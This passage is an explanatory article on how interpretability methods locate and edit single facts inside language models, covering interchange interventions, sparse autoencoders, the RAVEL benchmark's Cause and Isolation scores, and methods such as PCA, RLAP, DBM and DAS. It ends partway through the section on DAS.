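# Testing whether interpretability methods can separate and selectively edit what a language model knows

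## What does it mean to separate and edit what a model knows?

A language model is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a text. Given "Paris is in the continent of", a capable model continues with "Europe"; given "People in Paris speak", it continues with "French". In that limited sense, the model knows two facts about Paris. Interpretability research studies how such networks arrive at their outputs, and several of its methods are meant to find the part of a model's internal state that encodes a single fact. To test such a method, researchers can alter that part so that the model places Paris in Asia, then check whether it still completes the second prompt with "French".

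In this setting, Paris is an entity, continent and language are its attributes, and Europe and French are the values of those attributes. Editing what the model knows means changing a value. Separating one attribute from the rest means changing its value without changing the other values.

### Where a model holds facts about Paris

A model first splits its prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In Llama2-7B, the model at the centre of *RAVEL* (2024), by Huang, Wu and colleagues, each vector has 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 layers. Every layer has two parts. The attention module mostly moves information from one token's position to another's, while the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) works on each position separately and often retrieves stored facts. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes an update and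 adds it, so that, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, the vector after layer $\ell$ is

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the vector once attention has made its addition. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step, layer normalisation.) The running total is the residual stream, and whatever a layer contributes to the answer has to pass through it.

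Huang and colleagues argue that a model probably gathers its information about a city in the residual stream at the last token of the city's name, so that is the natural place to look for facts about the city. Models of this kind process text from left to right, so in "Paris is in the continent of" the model builds the Paris vector before it reaches any word of the question. The vector therefore has to serve every question that might follow, whether about continent, country, language or time zone.

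### Why single neurons are the wrong place to cut

A neuron here means one coordinate of an internal vector. Most neurons are polysemantic, which means that each responds to several unrelated concepts, so changing one affects the model's behaviour on all of them. There is therefore usually no neuron that holds only the continent and another that holds only the language.

A popular explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which says that a model stores more features than its vectors have dimensions, so many features must share the same coordinates. Barez and colleagues caution that this remains a hypothesis for large models, since polysemantic neurons can also arise when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. A simpler explanation applies to the residual stream. Inside an MLP, a nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately, which makes the individual coordinates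 somewhat special. No operation in the residual stream singles out coordinates in this way, so a concept may lie along any direction.

To see what goes wrong, suppose a model stores a continent number $c$ and a language number $l$ in two neurons, with neuron 1 holding $c + l$ and neuron 2 holding $c - l$.

| State | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Continent $c$ | Language $l$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 4 | −2 | 1 | 3 |
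| Tokyo | 7 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Paris with Tokyo's neuron 1 | 7 | −2 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Paris with Tokyo's $c$ | 8 | 2 | 5 | 3 |

Copying neuron 1 from Tokyo to Paris gives both attributes values that belong to neither city. Copying $c$ changes both neurons, which changes the continent and leaves the other attribute as it was. The facts in this toy model are therefore perfectly separable, but not by editing individual neurons.

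### Featurizers, features and sparse autoencoders

We get from neurons to $c$ and $l$ with a featurizer, which maps an internal vector to a new set of coordinates and back. *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), formally defines the featurizer as an invertible function $\mathcal{F}$ and a feature as a set of coordinates in the new space. One standard choice is to rotate the vector. Another is to leave it unchanged, in which case the features are sets of neurons.

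*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) observes that researchers in mechanistic interpretability commonly use "feature" to mean any meaningful piece of information that can be extracted from a model's activations, without assuming anything about what generated the data. Barez and colleagues also require a feature's activation to predict a concept and have a causal bearing on it. Here, a feature is the coordinate, set of coordinates or subspace that a method identifies as carrying one attribute. That identification is a hypothesis until someone tests it by intervening on the feature.

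Some methods learn a featurizer from examples of the edit that they are supposed to produce. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns one without labels. Its encoder turns a vector $x$ into a longer list of numbers $f$, whose entries are the latents, and its decoder tries to rebuild $x$ from them:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D f + b_D.$$

The function ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, which lets most latents be silent on any given input. Training adjusts the weights $W$ and offsets $b$ to minimise

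$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1 .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second adds up the sizes of the latents, so that training favours having few latents active, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this term. Huang and colleagues expanded each 4,096-number vector from Llama2-7B into 16,384 latents. Ideally, one small group of these will represent the continent.

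The loss has no term for continents, though, and a low loss does not guarantee useful latents. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for SAEs, that an autoencoder of unlimited width with one active latent at a time could in theory reconstruct everything perfectly and still give no insight into the model. An SAE also loses whatever its decoder fails to rebuild, whereas a rotation is reversible up to rounding. The more the SAE loses, the less the experiment is about the original model.

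### The interchange intervention

Researchers use an interchange intervention to find out what a feature does. They run the model on a base prompt, set the feature to the value it has on a source prompt, and observe the model's answer.

1. Run the model on the source prompt "Tokyo is a large city". At a chosen layer, take the residual stream vector at the last token of "Tokyo", pass it through the featurizer and record the value of the feature.
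2. Run the model on the base prompt "Paris is in the continent of" up to the same layer, and pass the Paris vector through the featurizer as well.
3. Overwrite the feature with the Tokyo value, leave all other coordinates alone, map the result back and put it into the residual stream in place of the Paris vector.
4. Let the remaining layers run and read off the next token.

For an invertible featurizer, the vector that goes back into the model is

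$$\hat{h} = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(m \odot \mathcal{F}(h_{\text{source}}) + (1 - m) \odot \mathcal{F}(h_{\text{base}})\big),$$

where $m$ is 1 on the coordinates that make up the feature and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. With an SAE the decoder takes the place of $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$.

If the model now answers "Asia", that is evidence that the feature carries the continent, since the source prompt never mentions a continent that the model could copy. Researchers then make the same swap in the base prompt "People in Paris speak". If the feature carries only the continent, the model should still answer "French". "Japanese" would mean that the swap also changed the language. The same method works for a city whose name takes several tokens. *HyperDAS* (2025), which presents a system for automating the search for features, gives an example in which replacing the value at "nna",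 the last token of "Vienna", with the value from Paris makes the model complete "Vienna is in" with "France".

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) described the procedure before it was used on city facts. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, they explain it with a hypothetical network that adds three numbers. Suppose the network first computes the sum of the first two at some internal location. If we run it on 1, 2, 3 but replace the contents of that location with what it holds for 4, 5, 6, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, which is not the correct sum for either input. Correctly predicting these hybrid answers for all pairs of inputs is a demanding test of a hypothesis, because the hypothesis must specify where an intermediate quantity is located and what the network does with it.

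Many papers call the procedure activation patching, a name that Mueller and colleagues note also covers cruder operations, such as setting activations to zero or adding noise to them. These cruder operations are open to the objection that most values one could write into a network never occur on any input, and the model's behaviour in such a state may reveal little about how it normally works. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) mentions experiments that multiply a feature's value by as much as 15. A value recorded from a real Tokyo prompt is at least one that the feature can take.

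However, the guarantee covers only the feature, and the whole vector may still be one that the model never produces. Grant and colleagues give a geometric example. If the natural states fill a disc of radius $r$, combining the first coordinate of $(r, 0)$ with the second coordinate of $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which lies outside the disc, at distance $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre. They also measured departures from natural states in real networks, for both SAE reconstructions and interchange interventions. Some are harmless because later layers ignore the difference. Others can activate pathways that are normally dormant and produce the expected answer through the wrong mechanism. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) recounts researchers' disagreement about how common this is in practice. Real values are still the better choice, but even with them, it can be unclear what a successful swap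 shows.

### Readable, used, separable

Researchers who report finding a city's continent inside a model may be making any of three claims. The weakest is that the information is readable. Researchers usually support this claim with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict an attribute from the model's internal vectors. If a probe can tell European cities from Asian ones from their vectors alone, the vectors contain the continent in some form. A stronger claim is that the model uses the information to produce its answers. The strongest claim, called separability or isolation, is that one can change the continent without changing anything else.

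A probe's ability to read information from a model does not show that the model uses it. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) explains that the probe and the model are different networks, so the probe's success is a correlation, and the model may ignore what the probe picks up. In experiments reported in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), probes reliably recovered linguistic properties from models that could not use those properties for their task. Geiger and colleagues built a small network in which a probe finds information that, by construction, has no causal role. Newer work treats this as settled. *What do your logits know?* (2026), for example, describes the residual stream as rich and redundant compared with the model's output, so a probe can find plenty of information there that plays no part in the next answer.

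Showing that a model uses a representation does not show that the facts in it can be edited separately, either. Swapping the entire vector at "Paris" for the one at "Tokyo" should change the continent, but also the language and everything else the vector holds. Swapping only selected neurons can have the same problem. Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, trained a procedure to pick neurons whose exchange would change a city's country but not its continent. At layer 1 of GPT-2 small, an early and much-studied model, the country changed as intended in 96% of test cases, but the continent answer stayed the same in only 46%. When the procedure could also learn a rotation of the vector, the figures were 94% and 93%. Most of the mixing therefore came from selecting individual neurons, since the model held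 the two facts in nearly separate directions.

Another reason a readable attribute may not be separable is that some facts determine others. A city's country determines its continent, so a probe for the continent can succeed by detecting the country, and its accuracy won't reveal this. In the two-neuron example, a probe that uses only neuron 1, with a threshold of 5.5, classifies Paris and Tokyo without error, even though swapping neuron 1 spoiled both attributes. High probe accuracy is compatible with any degree of entanglement, and only an intervention that also checks the other attributes can measure that entanglement.

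### Temporary edits and lasting ones

An interchange intervention changes activations, the numbers a model computes for each prompt, but not the weights, the numbers fixed in training. Once the researcher stops intervening, the model again outputs that Paris is in Europe. Steering, which adds a chosen vector to the residual stream to shift the output in some direction, is also temporary, although a developer can apply it on every run.

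Knowledge editing usually means changing the weights, so that the new answer persists without further intervention. Editing methods such as ROME first use causal tracing, an experiment on activations, to find the MLP blocks that matter most for recalling a fact, and then rewrite weights in those blocks. But Barez and colleagues warn that locating a mechanism, even with causal evidence, does not by itself give reliable control over the behaviour. Chaudhary and Geiger say that steering and model editing concern how to control a model, while their own tests examine how the model constructs and manipulates its representations. An interchange intervention that moves Paris to Asia is therefore a way to study those representations, and the edit need not be useful in itself.

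### What a method should achieve

Huang and colleagues built the benchmark RAVEL (Resolving Attribute-Value Entanglements in Language Models) for such measurements, and they set four aims for the methods it tests. A method should be faithful, meaning that it describes the model under study accurately. An SAE with a large reconstruction error struggles to meet this aim because its edits act on a degraded copy of the original vector. The method should also be causal, meaning that it identifies effects on the model's outputs, which a probe alone does not do. Its findings should generalize to similar inputs that the model also gets right, so a continent feature that works for the cities in the training set has to work for other cities too. Finally, the method should isolate individual concepts.

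Faithfulness and isolation can conflict. If a model stores two attributes inseparably, a faithful method will fail to isolate them, and Huang and colleagues count such a failure as a finding about how the model organises its knowledge. A poor result for one method on one pair of attributes could therefore mean either that the method is weak or that the model entangles the attributes. If a second method separates the same pair in the same model, as the learned rotation did for country and continent in GPT-2 small, then the first method was too weak.

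## How does the RAVEL benchmark test and score an edit?

One successful swap between Paris and Tokyo is weak evidence, because the method may work only for those two cities. In RAVEL, Huang and colleagues repeat the swap over thousands of pairs of prompts. They count how often the intended attribute takes the source entity's value and how often the other attributes keep their original values.

### The facts and the prompts

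The benchmark covers five entity types and 23 attributes. Every entity has a value for every attribute of its type. The table gives the size of the full dataset and, after each slash, the size of the version for Llama2-7B, which contains only material the model handles well.

| Entity type | Attributes | Entities | Prompt templates | Llama2-7B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | country, continent, language, latitude, longitude, time zone | 3,552 / 800 | 150 / 90 | 97.1% |
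| Nobel laureate | field, award year, birth year, country of birth, gender | 928 / 600 | 100 / 60 | 94.3% |
| Verb | definition, past tense, pronunciation, third-person singular | 986 / 600 | 60 / 40 | 95.1% |
| Physical object | biological category, colour, size, texture | 563 / 400 | 60 / 40 | 94.3% |
| Occupation | duty, gender bias, industry, work location | 799 / 400 | 50 / 30 | 96.4% |

Huang and colleagues wanted attributes that are related in different ways. A city's country determines its continent, whereas its time zone is only a good clue to its country. Latitude and longitude are only weakly correlated, but both are numbers in the same format, so a method can't separate them by the type of answer.

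A template is a prompt with a blank for the entity. Filling in the blank gives an attribute prompt, such as "Paris is in the continent of". Some templates imitate structured data, with a field for the city and an empty field for the continent. Others begin with a solved example, such as "Toronto is in Canada", before the city under test. The example indicates what kind of answer is expected before the model processes the city's name, so its vector for the name could reflect the question as well as the city.

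Entity prompts avoid this problem. They are sentences from Wikipedia that mention an entity without asking for any of its attributes, like "Tokyo is a large city". The base must be an attribute prompt, so that there is an answer to check, but the source can be either kind.

The filtering matters because if a model can't name the language people speak in a city, there is no way to test whether an edit preserved that knowledge. For each entity type, Huang and colleagues ranked the entities by the model's accuracy over all templates, ranked the templates by its accuracy over all entities, and kept the top of both lists. Some wrong answers remain, so the accuracies in the table are between 94% and 97%.

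The standard for a correct answer also varies. A latitude or longitude may be off by up to 2 degrees, and a pronunciation may use a different transcription. The researchers checked definitions and job duties by hand. "Gender bias" has no correct value, so they checked whether the model used pronouns consistently for an occupation. The scores therefore apply to the facts a model recalls most reliably and provide little evidence about facts it recalls less reliably.

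### Unseen entities and unseen prompts

Huang and colleagues divide RAVEL's data in two ways, so that a feature found on one part of the data can be tested on another. The Entity split puts half of the entities in a training set, a quarter in a development set for choosing settings, and a quarter in the final test set. All three sets use the same templates. The Context split divides each attribute's templates in the same proportions and uses the same entities in all three sets.

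The Entity split tests a continent feature on new cities, and the Context split tests it on new wording. A method could pass the Context test by learning something specific to each city, without finding anything that cities on the same continent have in common.

Huang and colleagues trained linear probes on vectors from layer 7 and measured their accuracy on the development sets. With familiar entities in new prompts (the Context split), every probe reached at least 99%. With new entities, accuracy was 96% for a city's continent, 78% for its country, 18% for its latitude and 1% for a laureate's birth year. We would expect the near-perfect Context results if a probe could simply memorise each entity's label.

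For verbs, the probes' accuracy on new entities was between 0% and 3%. This is less serious than it seems, because each of the 986 verbs has its own past tense, and a classifier trained on "walked" and "wrote" has no label for the past tense of a verb that wasn't in its training data. An interchange intervention doesn't need labels like these. It copies the feature's value from the source prompt, and the model then produces the word, so a feature can transfer values that never occurred in its training data.

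### From swaps to a score

The symbol $A_E$ denotes the correct value of attribute $A$ for entity $E$. For example, if $A$ is continent and $E$ is Paris, $A_E$ is Europe. The expression $\mathrm{II}(F, x, x')$ denotes the model's answer to base prompt $x$ after an interchange intervention sets feature $F$ to its value from source prompt $x'$. The base prompt is about $E$, and the source prompt is about another entity, $E'$.

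The Cause score of a feature that is supposed to carry $A$ is the share of swaps, on base prompts about $A$, after which the model gives the source entity's value:

$$\mathrm{Cause}(A, F) = \Pr\big[\mathrm{II}(F, x, x') = A_{E'}\big].$$

For the Isolation score, the researchers make the same swap on base prompts about each of the other attributes $B$ and count how often the model gives the base entity's correct value. They compute this share for each attribute separately and then average over them:

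$$\mathrm{Iso}(A, F) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}| - 1} \sum_{B \neq A} \Pr\big[\mathrm{II}(F, x_B, x') = B_E\big],$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of attributes for that type of entity and $x_B$ is a base prompt about $B$. The disentanglement score is the average of the two:

$$\mathrm{Disentangle}(A, F) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\mathrm{Cause}(A, F) + \mathrm{Iso}(A, F)\big].$$

Cause requires the model's answer to match the source's value. If the source is Tokyo and the model places Paris in Africa instead of Asia, the swap fails. Isolation compares the answer with the correct value, not with the model's answer before the swap, so a mistake that the model would have made anyway lowers the score.

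As an example, take a continent feature found by multi-task distributed alignment search (MDAS), a method that learns a subspace by training on swaps of this kind. On the Entity split, the feature has an Isolation score of 92.1 and a Cause score of 69.2, both in percent. So in 69.2% of the swaps on continent prompts, the model answered with the source city's continent. In the other 30.8% it either kept the old continent or said something else, and the Cause score does not distinguish these outcomes. On prompts about country, language, latitude, longitude and time zone, the model gave the base city's correct value in 92.1% of cases, averaged over the five attributes. Some of the missing 7.9 points may have nothing to do with the edit, since Llama2-7B gets 2.9% of its city prompts wrong without any intervention. The disentanglement score is

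$$\frac{92.1 + 69.2}{2} = 80.65,$$

or 80.7 after rounding. Huang and colleagues average such scores over the attributes of each entity type, and then over the five types, to get one number per method and split. For MDAS on the Entity split that number is 60.1.

### What a useless edit scores

An edit can score just under 50 even if swapping the feature never changes an answer, so zero is not the natural baseline for this scale. Isolation would then equal the model's ordinary accuracy on the other attributes, and Cause would be zero if the two entities always have different values. Using the accuracies in the table, the score would be about 49 for cities (half of 97.1) and about 48 averaged over the five types. These figures are calculated from the table and are not published results.

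Pairs in which the base and source have the same value would inflate the Cause score. If the base is Paris and the source is Rome, the model should answer "Europe" when asked for the continent whether or not the swap did anything, so an edit that does nothing would earn a point for Cause. Huang and colleagues do not say how they handle such pairs, but their results suggest that they leave them out, at least when they measure Cause. Objects in RAVEL have only four possible sizes (millimetres, centimetres, metres and kilometres), so at least a quarter of randomly drawn pairs would have the same size. One method that learns which neurons to swap has an Isolation score of 98.0 and a Cause score of 2.0 for size. It evidently changes almost nothing, so with random pairs its Cause score should have been around 25 or higher.

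The opposite extreme is to swap the whole vector, whichever attribute is being tested. Huang and colleagues report that this baseline scores 40.5 on the Entity split and 39.5 on the Context split. A perfect Cause score with no isolation would also average 50. On the Entity split, Cause and Isolation add up to only 81, so even replacing everything at that location fails to produce the source's value at least 19% of the time.

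This is probably because the swap affects only one token at one layer. When a city's name takes several tokens, the earlier ones still belong to the base city. Tokens after the name may also have already picked up information from the original vector at lower layers. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that attributes may be spread over several tokens or layers, and they describe their choice of location as a simplification to establish baseline results.

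These two useless edits are the extremes of feature size. A feature with no coordinates changes nothing, and a feature with all of them swaps the whole vector. When Huang and colleagues varied feature size from about 1% to about 50% of the available dimensions, larger features generally had higher Cause scores and lower Isolation scores. Most methods have a setting that controls feature size, and the researchers chose the setting with the best average on the development set. This choice can therefore push a method that cannot separate an attribute towards whichever extreme scores higher.

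### Why the average needs its two parts

The score averages Cause and Isolation, so a one-point gain in Isolation offsets a one-point loss in Cause. Very different edits can therefore have nearly the same score, as these results from the Entity split show. DAS (distributed alignment search) is the version of MDAS that trains only for Cause.

| Feature | Isolation | Cause | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
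| City's continent, MDAS | 92.1 | 69.2 | 80.7 |
| Object's size, learned choice of neurons | 98.0 | 2.0 | 50.0 |
| Verb's definition, DAS | 90.3 | 12.0 | 51.2 |
| Verb's past tense, DAS | 11.9 | 92.0 | 52.0 |

The definition edit mostly leaves the model's output unchanged, while the past-tense edit changes nearly all of the verb's attributes. Neither edit separates one attribute from the rest, and their average scores are less than a point apart.

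Reporting the Cause and Isolation scores separately helps only if both refer to a single attribute. Over all four verb attributes, DAS averages 52.3 for Cause and 51.3 for Isolation, but no verb attribute has scores like that. The averages combine two opposite failures. Definition and pronunciation barely change when DAS tries to edit them, while editing the features for past tense and third-person singular also changes most of the other attributes.

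The geometric mean, which is the square root of the product of the two scores, would make such cases easier to spot. It gives the size edit $\sqrt{98.0 \times 2.0} = 14$ instead of 50 and leaves the continent edit at about 80. The arithmetic mean is defensible for ranking methods that all score reasonably well on both measures, but it is a poor guide when it is near 50.

Isolation is itself an average, so it can hide a failure on one attribute. If a continent edit preserved four of the other five attributes perfectly and always changed the fifth, Isolation would still be 80. Huang and colleagues describe a continent feature whose swap also changes the time zone 62% of the time. To find out whether editing one attribute leaves another intact, we need the score for that pair.

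### How later benchmarks changed the test

SAEBench, a suite of SAE tests by Karvonen and colleagues, includes a version of RAVEL. For Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, it covers only cities and Nobel laureates, with three attributes of each. It leaves out verbs, objects and occupations, as well as the latitude and longitude of cities. It uses the 500 entities and 90 templates on which the model was most accurate.

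Karvonen and colleagues also changed how a method picks the latents to swap. Huang and colleagues used a linear probe to predict the attribute and kept the latents with large enough weights. Karvonen and colleagues train a binary mask on 7,000 examples, half rewarding Cause and half Isolation, and test it on 3,000 others. Because the mask is trained on the same kind of swap that the test scores, an autoencoder could do better under this procedure even if its latents did not change.

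An autoencoder fails to rebuild part of the vector. Researchers can add this missing part back after the edit, so that only the chosen latents change. Karvonen and colleagues do so in some of their other tests but not in this one, because it often lowered the disentanglement score by about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Without the missing part, even the do-nothing edit alters the vector, so reconstruction errors can lower the Isolation score.

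Mueller and colleagues narrowed the test further for the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB). They kept only cities, with the attributes country, continent and language, but ran the test on two models. Gemma-2 2B answered 70.5% of the prompts correctly and Llama-3.1 8B answered 66.5%, and the researchers removed the prompts answered incorrectly. Half of the source prompts are Wikipedia sentences, and the other half ask for a different attribute than the base prompt does.

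MIB reports a single score, interchange intervention accuracy, instead of separate scores for Cause and Isolation. This is the share of swaps after which the model gives the answer that a simple causal model predicts. In that causal model, the city has three independent attributes, and the question determines which one becomes the output. An edit to the continent should therefore change the answer to a continent question and no other. Since half of the base prompts are about the edited attribute, the result is close to an average of Cause and Isolation. But readers can't recover the two scores from it, so an accuracy near 50% could come from an edit that changes too few answers or too many.

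| | Original RAVEL | SAEBench version | MIB version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama2-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B |
| Entity types | all five | cities, Nobel laureates | cities |
| Attributes | 23 | country, continent, language; country of birth, field, gender | country, continent, language |
| Filtering | most accurate entities and templates | most accurate entities and templates | removal of wrong answers |
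| Choice of SAE latents | linear probe | mask trained for Cause and Isolation | mask trained on the predicted answers |
| SAE's missing remainder | left out | left out | added back |
| Reported result | Cause, Isolation and average | Cause, Isolation and average | one accuracy figure |

The choice of attributes alone can change a score substantially. MDAS averages 60.1 over all of RAVEL on the Entity split. In the same published results for the same model, the average rises to 73.4 over just the six attributes in SAEBench, which exclude the verbs and other difficult attributes. Karvonen and colleagues report 0.87 for their own supervised reference method, which combines MDAS with a learned mask. Reading the gap between 60 and 87 as progress in interpretability would be a mistake.

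The whole-vector swap gives another check because it involves no learned feature whose quality could vary. It scores about 40 in the original test. In MIB, its accuracy at the best layer is between 53% and 62%, depending on the model and attribute. These differences must come from the models, prompts and scoring.

Even within one version of the benchmark, scores are harder to compare across models, since the models may store different facts, with different degrees of entanglement. Karvonen and colleagues caution that most SAEBench measures are for comparing autoencoders trained on the same model. Scores of 0.7 for one autoencoder and 0.6 for another can be compared if both were tested on the same model with the same swaps. Otherwise, the higher score may be due to an easier test.

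## How do the methods find the part of a representation that carries one attribute?

In the earlier two-neuron model, neuron 1 holds $c + l$ and neuron 2 holds $c - l$. In this example, $c$ stands for a city's country and $l$ for its language. The base city has $c = 1$ and $l = 1$, so its vector is $(2, 0)$. The source city has $c = 3$ and $l = -1$, so its vector is $(2, 4)$. We want to change the base city's country to the source city's and leave the base city's language unchanged.

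| Edit to the base city | Vector | Country $c$ | Language $l$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Swap neuron 1 | (2, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Swap neuron 2 | (2, 4) | 3 | −1 |
| Swap both neurons | (2, 4) | 3 | −1 |
| Swap along the direction (1, 1) | (4, 2) | 3 | 1 |

Neuron 1 has the same value for both cities, so swapping it does nothing. Swapping neuron 2 turns the base city into the source city. No choice of neurons gives the edit we want. But raising $c$ by 1 adds 1 to both neurons, so the country lies along the direction $(1, 1)$, and swapping only that component works. If $w = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ is this direction scaled to length 1, the edit is

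$$\hat{h} = h_{\text{base}} + w w^\top (h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}}) = (2, 0) + (2, 2) = (4, 2).$$

We know the right direction here only because we built the example. In Llama2-7B the vector has 4,096 coordinates, and a method has to find the relevant directions from data. The method needs a featurizer to supply the coordinates and a way to select those that make up the feature, though some methods do both at once. Some methods learn without any information about the attribute, some learn from its correct values, and some learn from the model's own answers after a swap.

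### Coordinates learned without labels

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a collection of vectors varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. These directions form the columns of an orthogonal matrix $P$, and the featurizer is the rotation $\mathcal{F}(h) = P^\top h$. Huang and colleagues first rescale every coordinate to mean 0 and variance 1, and undo the rescaling after the edit.

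A direction of high variance can mix several attributes. In the two-neuron example, suppose that $c$ and $l$ have equal variance across cities and are correlated. The covariance of the two neurons is $\mathrm{Var}(c) - \mathrm{Var}(l) = 0$, so PCA on the raw vectors returns the neurons themselves, and each neuron mixes $c$ and $l$.

A sparse autoencoder also learns its coordinates without labels, but it can learn more of them than the vector has dimensions. For each entity type, Huang and colleagues trained on vectors from 100,000 Wikipedia sentences that mention an entity from the training set. To edit the model, they swap some of the latents and decode the result:

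$$\hat{h} = W_D\big(m \odot f_{\text{source}} + (1 - m) \odot f_{\text{base}}\big) + b_D.$$

Each latent contributes its own column of $W_D$, and the columns need not be at right angles. In the two-neuron example, the autoencoder would separate the facts if some of its columns lay along $(1, 1)$ and the rest along $(1, -1)$. One attribute may well need several latents. If one latent is active for European cities and another for Asian ones, changing Paris's continent to Asia means deactivating the first and activating the second, so the feature has to include both.

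PCA and the autoencoder don't identify which coordinates carry the continent, so Huang and colleagues train a linear classifier to predict a city's continent from the new coordinates. The training includes an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the weights and pushes most weights to zero. The feature consists of the coordinates whose weight exceeds a small threshold $\epsilon$, and a stronger penalty leaves fewer coordinates in it.

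With PCA, the classifier mostly selected the first few components, which have the most variance, and the largest feature scored best for most attributes. We would expect this if the components mix attributes, because no small set of components would then be enough to change one attribute.

The classifier needs the correct continent for every training city, yet Huang and colleagues list the supervision for both methods as "None". This is accurate for the featurizer, but both methods use labels to select the feature.

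### Finding an attribute by erasing it

The relaxed linear adversarial probe (RLAP) uses the same labels to learn the directions themselves. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues introduced it in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022) to delete a concept from vectors that a model had already learned. They mainly used it to remove gender from representations of words and texts, so that no linear classifier could recover it, while changing the vectors as little as possible.

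Let $W$ be a matrix whose $k$ rows are directions of length 1 at right angles to each other. Multiplying a vector $h$ by $I - W^\top W$ deletes its components along those directions. RLAP trains $W$ against a linear classifier with weights $\theta$:

$$\min_{\theta} \max_{W} \sum_{x} \mathrm{CE}\big(\theta^\top (I - W^\top W)\, h_x,\; A_{E_x}\big).$$

Here $h_x$ is the vector for the entity in prompt $x$, and $A_{E_x}$ is the correct value of the attribute. CE is the cross-entropy, which is low when the classifier gives the correct value a high probability. Training $\theta$ lowers the cross-entropy, and training $W$ raises it by deleting whatever the classifier uses.

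Ravfogel and colleagues alternate between a gradient step on the classifier and one on the deletion matrix. After each step on the matrix, they move it back into the permitted set. Searching only the deletion matrices is hard because the average of two is generally not a deletion matrix, so the permitted set also includes these averages. The "relaxed" in the method's name refers to this larger set.

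An older method, iterative nullspace projection, trains a classifier, deletes the direction the classifier used, and repeats this on what is left. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that, for linear regression, this method can delete more directions than necessary. *LEACE* (2023) later gave a formula for linear erasure that needs no alternating search.

For RAVEL, Huang and colleagues swap the $k$ directions between base and source instead of deleting them. The reasoning is that if deleting these directions stops the classifier from identifying the attribute, they must contain the information about it. But they may also contain information about other attributes.

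In the two-neuron example, let $c$ and $l$ each have variance 1 and let their covariance be 0.5. Deleting $(1, 1)$ removes $c$ but leaves $l$, which still partly predicts $c$. For linear regression, Ravfogel and colleagues show that the exact direction to delete is the covariance of the vector with the target, which here is $(1.5, 0.5)$. Moving along this direction changes $l$ half as much as $c$. Swapping this component gives the base city the vector $(3.2, 0.4)$, which raises $c$ only from 1 to 1.8 and also raises $l$ from 1 to 1.4. The best direction for erasing the country is therefore a poor one for editing it. RLAP trains a classifier instead of a regression, but its objective can also favor deleting correlated information.

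RLAP's training also never runs the layers after the vector, so it doesn't test whether the model uses the directions it finds. Researchers must choose $k$, and Ravfogel and colleagues recommend the smallest value that maximises the classifier's error, to limit the damage to the vectors. Huang and colleagues tried 32, 128, 512 and 2,048 and kept the value with the best disentanglement score on the development set. This was usually 32 or 128 for attributes that a linear classifier could predict well.

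### Learning which neurons to swap

Differential binary masking (DBM) learns from the model's answers after an interchange intervention. Researchers call this counterfactual supervision because the desired answer is the one the model should give if, for example, Paris were on the same continent as Tokyo.

DBM leaves the vector in its original coordinates and learns a binary mask over the neurons. A gradient can't guide a choice between 0 and 1 directly, so DBM gives each neuron $i$ an adjustable number $m_i$ and swaps it partially:

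$$\hat{h} = \big(1 - \sigma(m/T)\big) \odot h_{\text{base}} + \sigma(m/T) \odot h_{\text{source}}, \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

The temperature $T$ falls during training. With $m_i = 0.5$, the edit moves neuron $i$ 62% of the way to its source value at $T = 1$ and 99.3% of the way at $T = 0.1$. By the end, nearly every neuron is either fully swapped or left alone. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DBM}} = \mathrm{CE}\big(\mathcal{M}_{\hat{h}}(x),\; A_{E'}\big) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1,$$

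where $\mathcal{M}_{\hat{h}}(x)$ is the model's output for the base prompt with $\hat{h}$ in place of the original vector, and $A_{E'}$ is the source entity's value. The second term is an L1 penalty that favours small features. It pulls each $m_i$ towards 0, where the sigmoid $\sigma$ equals one half, and the final selection keeps only neurons whose sigmoid is close to 1.

An earlier version, in *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking* (2021), limited the number of neurons directly. It also learned what value to write into them, whereas the version in RAVEL copies the value from the source prompt.

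A mask can select most of the vector. When Chaudhary and Geiger trained masks at layer 1 of GPT-2 small without an L1 penalty, the mask for changing the country selected 89% of the neurons. The two-neuron example has only four possible masks, and the opening table shows that none of them works. DBM cannot swap along $(1, 1)$, however well it trains.

### Learning directions from swaps

Distributed alignment search (DAS) removes this restriction. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* to test whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. They illustrate it with a two-neuron network that computes whether two inputs are both true. The network's weights rotate the pair of inputs by 20°, so each neuron holds a mixture of both inputs.

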